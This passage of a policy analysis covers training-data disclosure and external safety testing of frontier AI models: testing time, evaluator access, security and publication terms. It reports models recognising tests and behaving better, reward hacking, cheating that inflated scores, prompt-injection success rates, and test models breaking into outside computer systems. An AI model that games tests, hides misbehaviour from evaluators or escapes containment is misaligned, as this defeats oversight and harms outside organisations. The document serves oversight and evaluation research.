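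There is still little evidence about the last gap. Shen and colleagues compare data summaries with nutrition labels, and cite research finding that most people neither understand nor use much of the information that companies must give them. This objection is weaker for data summaries than for food labels, because the likely readers are publishers, regulators and researchers, and a disclosure can be worthwhile even if only one well-informed reader uses it. A newspaper's lawyer can get a crawler blocked knowing only its name, and researchers who know which version of Common Crawl a developer used could search it on behalf of thousands of authors. So far, though, the summaries have given such readers very little useful information.

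### Contents without reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) goes further and argues that better lists would not help much either, because knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why the developer included it, and people need the reasons to challenge the decision. The paper gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Developers also describe their datasets afterwards as though they had followed a tidy plan, when in practice they improvised and could have chosen differently.

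Orr is right that the current summaries hide decisions of this kind. OpenAI said several times in its summary for Astra that it had filtered data "for quality and safety", without defining quality. A list of websites would not reveal a filter that favoured formal English, for example.

Many people need to know what is in the training data and can manage without the developer's reasons for choosing it. An illustrator wants to know whether her drawings are in the dataset, and an evaluator wants to know whether the test questions are. Reasons are also easier to invent. A company can always write a respectable explanation of its filter, but an auditor with access to the data can count how much text the filter removed in each language. Developers should disclose both the contents and their reasons, and outsiders should trust the reasons more when the contents match them.

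A similar problem affects test reports. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, so that regulators could see what each developer had decided without dictating the choices themselves. The three system cards from 2025 all lacked a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's mind, which this taxonomy would supply.

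### Weak laws or a weak idea

The grades for the EU summaries are good evidence that data disclosure can work, even though some developers wrote vague summaries. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative filled in the same form as OpenAI with far less money and fewer staff, and the graders found their answers both clear and useful. The comparison is not entirely fair, since these developers chose to be open, have smaller and simpler datasets, have fewer secrets to protect, and have less reason to fear a lawsuit. But it shows that a developer who wants to write a useful summary can do so with this form.

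The two laws on training data have failed for different reasons. California requires so little that OpenAI could plausibly comply in under 300 words. Its legislature could fix this by requiring specific facts, such as the names of the largest sources, but the stricter law would then face a stronger version of xAI's trade-secret claim. The EU already requires some of these facts but has not yet got them from the largest developers, so the AI Office could make considerable progress by insisting on complete answers.

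Neither law covers the facts that matter most for interpreting test results. A developer could answer every question on the EU form fully and honestly without revealing how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it advertises, whether it trained the model on situations resembling a safety test, or how much dangerous material it filtered out. The Commission intends to revise the form over time and could add questions about all three. Developers could answer them with a few figures, without naming any data sources.

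## What external testing covers now and what it misses

Adding a few figures to the EU's form would help readers interpret the tests a developer chose to run, but would not reveal dangers that nobody tested for. External evaluators can look for such dangers. However, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and finds that developers did 68% themselves. The external evaluators are few, and several developers use the same ones.

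An external test is more useful if the evaluator has enough time and access, covers the right risks, imitates real use, and starts before the model can do harm. Its usefulness also depends on whether the developer can choose the evaluator or withhold the findings.

### How long evaluators have

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days to test two early versions of GPT-5.5. The table shows these and other published durations from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand.

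| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
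| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations of systemic risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long.

The fall from three weeks to eight days compares two organisations, METR and AISI, that do different work. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models is better evidence that testing time is shrinking. It had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5, about six of them working days, and only three working days for Opus 4.6 less than three months later. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators said in the summer of 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Developers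 publish no duration for many models, so the overall trend is uncertain.

An evaluator with only a few days can run its existing tests but can rarely design new ones. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. That was more honest than hastily clearing the model, but it left readers of the system card without results from those experiments.

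### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. These internals might help the evaluator tell whether the model has recognised a test or is doing badly on purpose.

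The December 2025 AI Safety Index compared how eight developers arranged external testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, based the index on public documents and companies' survey answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025). In the table, a "helpful-only" model is one that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

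| Developer and model | Deepest access | Longest access | External tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | 2–3 weeks | No |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, filters off | 3–5 weeks | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | Yes |
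| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version of the model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No external testing mentioned | – | – |

Judging by the table alone, xAI gave outsiders the best access, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they found. The eight experts who graded the index gave the company a D overall.

Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should get adequate access to the model, for instance to its activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get information such as relevant training data and earlier test results. None of the companies in the comparison reported giving evaluators access to a model's internals or training data, so their evaluators probably could not check whether a developer had trained its model on situations like those in a safety test.

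Even black-box access has practical limits. Google and xAI capped the number of requests an evaluator could send. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its limit, which rules out large tests.

Evaluators see even less of the company than of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most external evaluations have given no access to a developer's live internal systems. An outsider who can only question the model cannot tell whether the company would notice an employee misusing it.

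OpenAI offered more in November 2026, when it announced that METR, Apollo Research and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its internal models and safeguards. Apollo will work inside the company for four months. But the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral observer, but the limits it describes come from the companies' own announcements.)

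### Which risks they test for

The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside testers of GPT-5. Eight focused on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous or deceptive behaviour, and ways around the model's safeguards. Only Microsoft's red team, a group that tries to make models misbehave, also covered "psychosocial harms", such as damage to users' mental health. As miclchen notes, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

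The wider record is similar. Reuel (2025) and 34 co-authors examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources of post-release evaluations. They found that tests of general capability were widespread, but coverage of bias, fairness, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices was uneven.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* attributes some of this to incentives. Journalists, company founders and social media users respond well to findings that a new model can do something frightening, so evaluators feel pressure to look for more such findings.

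A better reason to put weapons and cyberattacks first is that if a model helps someone spread a pathogen, many people could die before anyone withdraws the model. Evaluators may have only a few days to test for these risks before release. They can study bias for months after release, and the developer can still correct it.

That argument works less well for harms that build up slowly. A person might become dependent on a chatbot over half a year, and to find out how common this is, researchers need to follow real users or see the company's records of their conversations. No test of a model can reveal how much electricity the developer used to train it or what it paid the people who labelled its data. Covering a wider range of risks would therefore require different information, not just more questions in existing tests.

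### Conversations and agents

A test can cover the right risk but imitate real use badly. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. One of its main concerns is single-prompt tests, because people often get harmful information from a model by asking for a little more each time.

Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user planning a romance scam. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

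This rule can change a result considerably. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. It would pass 99% of single-prompt tests, but in a conversation with 20 answers its chance of failing would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A persistent user could do better than this, since each answer helps him to choose the next question.

Long conversations are harder to grade. Evaluators usually need another AI model to read thousands of them, and Anthropic notes that these graders may score longer answers higher. A grader may also pass an answer that gives dangerous information because it includes a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI graders against human experts. An evaluator with three days and capped access to the model would struggle to do both the grading and the checking.

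Counting refusals can mislead. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well on a test that rewards refusal, but it would fail a user in crisis, who may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic wants testers to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. One of its system cards reports the two separately and also has sections on long conversations, self-harm and eating disorders.

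Agents, which can run code and use other tools, need their own tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent can do harm through its actions even if everything it writes is polite, so the tester has to build an environment for it to act in and record what it does there.

These environments are expensive to build. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

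Realistic tests can also be dangerous. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. That was sensible, but a test without internet access is a weaker guide to how an agent will behave when it has that access in ordinary use.

### Testing before release, or earlier

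Most proposals to broaden external testing would give evaluators more time and access before a model's release. METR's January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that this is the wrong priority. It accepts that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, because they mainly endanger the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research.

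A developer can stop public misuse by withdrawing a model, and internal misuse by forbidding staff to use it, but a thief can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not to train one that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company. It also called for stronger security, monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models.

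METR described the existing tests as probably necessary but insufficient, and thought the other measures were far more neglected. Its disagreement with people who want more pre-release testing is therefore about where to put extra effort.

This argument has grown stronger as developers use AI agents more in their own work. The external tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, now argues that testing should happen during training, since "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

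Early testing has its own weaknesses. A half-trained model may be less capable than the finished one, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests as training continued. Developers also tend to finish their safeguards late, so early tests may miss them. Evaluators are already short of time, and Fortune (2026) points out that most of the expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. If earlier tests took staff from later ones, the public could lose some protection against misuse by customers.

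Some testing has moved earlier since METR's post. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process that precedes internal deployment and includes notes on unreleased models, though the company wrote the report itself. METR followed its pilot assessment of four companies' internal risks with a second exercise from August to October 2026. However, a developer can train and start using a new model between these exercises.

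### What outsiders could see in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the Science article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Holz is slightly too pessimistic about discovery. Tech Policy Press notes that Hugging Face, one of the victims, detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. So an outsider could discover the break-in, but apparently not that a company's test of its models had caused it. Even the developers did not always notice such incidents at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says the company found its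 three cases by reviewing its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done that, because only Anthropic had all the records.

Outsiders later verified part of OpenAI's account, but only because OpenAI let them in. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at the company over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

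The incidents support METR's argument about timing, because the harm happened before any public release. But the models broke out during tests of their abilities, so running dangerous tests earlier would not make anyone safer unless the developer also contained the models properly.

### Who pays, chooses and publishes

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes evaluators who are independent of the developer from contractors the developer has hired, whom it calls second parties. Under this definition, much of what developers call third-party testing is second-party testing. Google, for example, pays its outside testers for their time. They choose their own methods, but Google's staff rate the severity of their findings and write the reports.

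Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as payment. Even METR, which accepts no payment, needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this also explains the short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator who complains publicly about having only three days to test a model may not be given access next time.

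The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when that is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public learns. For example, Mother Jones reports that under OpenAI's arrangements from November, the company can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which OpenAI staff they may speak to.

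Companies also influence what evaluators publish. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after the company reviewed and possibly redacted the text. OpenAI required evaluators to get its approval before publishing anything about pre-release tests, and had the final say over what its system card reported about them. Evaluators who tested GPT-5 independently after its release could publish freely. Z.ai let evaluators publish without approval once the model was out, although its named evaluator is an academy under China's industry ministry and may have its own reasons for caution.

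A company has a fair reason to check an external tester's draft report for secrets, but readers can rarely tell whether a redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation.

Public money can reduce some of external testers' dependence on AI developers. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the European Commission has hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human control. This gives METR a client that does not sell AI models, but its other work still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

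### Testing without permission

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it without asking its developer. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares released models on 17 tests, mostly of how models behave as agents. It covers some risks that pre-release testers often neglect, such as ideological bias and "dark patterns" (tricks that manipulate users).

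One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios, so the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may mean little, but the gap between those two companies and the other two is too large to dismiss.

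Google's newer models did best on a different test, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single ranking of developers by "safety" would hide how their results differ between tests. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which supports Anthropic's warning about single-prompt tests.

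Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. It developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, its platform hosted tests of GPT-5 before release, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Nvidia's bad result suggests the partnership did not lead to favourable treatment. Other people can also test the same models, so readers don't have to rely on Gray Swan's integrity alone.

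They can compare its findings with a second index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company's own test checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

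This kind of testing avoids the problems of permission and publication, and evaluators can take as long as they like. But it starts only after customers have started using the model, and it cannot cover models that a company keeps for itself. For closed models, it also measures only the version with safeguards, so it is a poor guide to what someone could do with stolen weights.

### Whether companies act on the findings

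Better tests would achieve little if developers ignored the results. The most systematic evidence on whether they do comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

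The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that a test had revealed a possible hazard in an identifiable developer's model, judged by developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for a significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, which the company had to attribute explicitly to the finding.

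The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did not respond much either. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures do not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems. A developer that fixed a weakness in its next model without crediting the tester would count as not having responded, and a company facing lawsuits might prefer not to publicize its fixes. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and the developer fixed before release, which may be the cases where companies respond best. It also leaves out findings that a company kept an evaluator from publishing.

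The study is much stronger evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell what a company did about a finding. An evaluator can sometimes find out by repeating a test of a released model on the next version, and Gray Swan's tracker should make such comparisons easier. To recheck a weakness in a company's internal safeguards, outsiders would need the company's permission.

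## What broader and more open external testing would require

Evaluators could recheck a company's internal fixes if their access terms allowed it. They now negotiate most of those terms in private, one company and one model at a time. Several groups have proposed common terms instead. These proposals cover much more than access, because an evaluator with full access may still leak information, run a bad test, or have no right to publish the results.

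### Access to the model, its data and enough time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has. It combines these into three Access Levels (ALs), which describe an evaluator's access, whereas the AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

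| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without refusal training or filters | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Adds activations, gradients and direct tests of the filters |
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; dangerous topics kept in; subjects of safety training | Same as AL1 | Breakdown of the contents; how the developer chose and filtered them |
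| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token, and they can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it, since

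1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can write out an answer and directly calculate how likely the model is to give it. The model could word the same advice in many other ways, so the result is only a minimum for the probability that it gives that advice.

The EU's Code of Practice normally expects developers whose models pose systemic risks to appoint independent external evaluators. It makes exceptions if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today.

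Charnock and colleagues' levels are least useful on training data. AL2 adds nothing to AL1 there because they based AL2 on what companies had already done, and they found no frontier company that had shown evaluators more. Yet they describe an intermediate disclosure that includes the share of the data covering dangerous topics and an estimate of how much of that material got past the filters. Companies would lose little by sharing these figures in confidence, so the figures belong in AL1.

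Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run controlled searches of the training data, but only at the most open level of access. Evaluators should be able to search for leaked test questions at lower levels too, because this doesn't require anyone to see the model's weights.

More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week cannot read thousands of pages of internal reports, and one who has the whole dataset but only black-box access to the model will struggle to find a backdoor.

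### White-box access for models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception already need more than black-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo and OpenAI measured this effect in o3 by editing the reasoning it wrote before acting, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have done. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

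Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model recognized a test without saying so. The model mentioned being tested in its reasoning in only 0.8% of cases.

At a minimum, Apollo wants external evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Some developers can suppress the internal signals associated with the model recognising a test, and Apollo wants external evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that they get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that external evaluators don't need it.

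Parity is a good rule because it would cover new methods even if no one updates the standard. But it would achieve little at a developer whose own testers never look inside the model. Apollo would also benefit from the access it asks for. Its evidence shows that black-box results can make a model look better behaved than it is, but is weaker evidence that outsiders could correct the error, because the methods for interpreting activations are new and can be wrong. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

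### Keeping the developer's secrets

Deeper access gives thieves more to steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the security risks of different kinds of access. The ratings followed three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The table shows some of them. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and a dash means the rating doesn't apply.

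| What the evaluator can do or see | Copying the model | Learning how to build it | Tampering | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
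| See the developer's test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The ability to change a model's weights or safeguards carries the most risk. The ratings for training data support the trade-secret argument for keeping detailed recipes private. They also support controlled searches, in which the evaluator gets an answer about the data but no copy of it.

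Google supported the project, and the ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Few of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite involved external evaluators, so the matrix cannot show how often evaluators leak. In one similar case, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Most of the remedies are ordinary security practice. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, log what evaluators do, limit each person's access to what the task requires, and make passwords expire when the work ends. Evaluators have to protect themselves too. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that attackers stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through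 an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it considered both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret

Evaluators also have material to protect, since a developer that receives held-out questions could train its next model on them. The EU's Code bars signatories from training, without permission, on what evaluators send when they monitor a model after release, or on the model's replies. Evaluators who test a model before release should ask for the same promise, along with a limit on how long the developer keeps the records.

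A developer's promise not to train on test questions is hard to check from outside, but an evaluator can hold some questions back. Suppose the evaluator writes 200 similar questions, splits them randomly into two halves, and uses only the first half to test an early version of the model. If the finished model scores 80% on the first half and 60% on the second, the gap is larger than chance would normally produce with 100 questions in each half. The developer may have trained the model on the first half, and the evaluator can ask to search the training data.

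A secure enclave could protect both sides without relying on promises. After both had approved the test program, the enclave would run it and release only the score. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that current enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Enclaves also suit a list of questions much better than a test in which an agent uses many tools for hours. For such agent tests, evaluators will probably have to rely on contracts and reserved tasks for some time.

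### Tests that support the claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators first state what a test is meant to show, because different claims need different set-ups. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, is especially important.

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and choose the harnesses in advance. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker the developer claims the safeguards can resist, with the resources that attacker would have.

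The token budget can change a test result considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute found that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should report the score as a minimum when performance is still rising.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, and a success is easy to recognise, the average cost per success is c / p. An attack that costs $50 to try and works 2% of the time therefore costs about $2,500 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 2% success rate may sound reassuring.

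The playbook also tells evaluators to look for faults that distort scores, including cheating, refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and to report how they handled them. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, for example, but lowered this to about 6 hours after people reviewed the apparent successes and removed those that came from cheating. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a shorter version of this advice, which is to ask what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

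OpenAI's advice is good, but two parts serve OpenAI better than the public. On contamination, it tells evaluators to prefer private or new tasks and to check whether a model can recite a test, but it doesn't offer to let them search the training data. It also asks evaluators who test the capabilities of OpenAI's models to include a run with its own product, Codex. That is a reasonable minimum because customers use Codex, as long as evaluators can also choose other tools. OpenAI leaves open how to test whether a model pursues goals of its own, the area where evaluators most need better methods.

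### Money, publication and legal protection

Few evaluators can afford to work unpaid, as METR does. Instead of paying evaluators directly, it would be better for developers to contribute to a common fund and let someone else choose and pay the evaluators from it. Evaluators' independence also depends on their staff's careers, because people move between evaluators and AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends this movement by comparing it to that between financial regulators and Wall Street, since expertise is rare in both fields. That is a fair reason to tolerate some movement, but the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would still help.

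External testers' right to publish matters as much as their funding. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, half the time the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

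People who test released models without an agreement with the developer need legal protection. A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of service, and could lose her account or be sued. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers report flaws in a standard form, that developers promise not to punish good-faith research, and that a shared centre pass each report to everyone affected. The centre would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

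The Code gives some external evaluators a similar protection. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who monitor a released model and respect certain limits, such as not misusing users' confidential data. A signatory can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding, which gives it time to fix the flaw without letting it suppress the result.

### Staff and computing

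Even with excellent terms, there could be too few external evaluators to make use of them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about team size is hard to dispute.

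More money would not solve this quickly, because most of the experts already work for the developers. Testing also takes more computing power as models improve. An evaluator who increases an agent's computing allowance tenfold, as the AI Security Institute did, may pay close to ten times as much for each attempt. Developers could cover that cost by giving evaluators free access to their models, as they already do for METR.

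Developers also have to spend staff time on security, preparing documents and answering questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person at the company to coordinate each evaluation, and using standard terms so that lawyers don't have to negotiate every agreement from the beginning. Standard terms would help small evaluators most, since they have the fewest lawyers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

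Developers themselves made the largest recent change in access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.

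Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can redact some details. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much more access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

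Anthropic compares the METR researchers to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI's arrangements from November are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

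Brookings, a think tank, stated the worry in the title of a September article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's work at Anthropic shows how the two can differ. From August to October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which no outsider could have included without this access.

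However, readers can't check METR's figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on questions where experts might disagree.

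Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify showing them to only one evaluator. A second organisation could read the same evidence in confidence and state publicly whether it agrees. McCandlish also said that this assessment was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators. Those evaluators have narrower redaction rules, and their first reports will show whether the rules allow more evidence to be disclosed.

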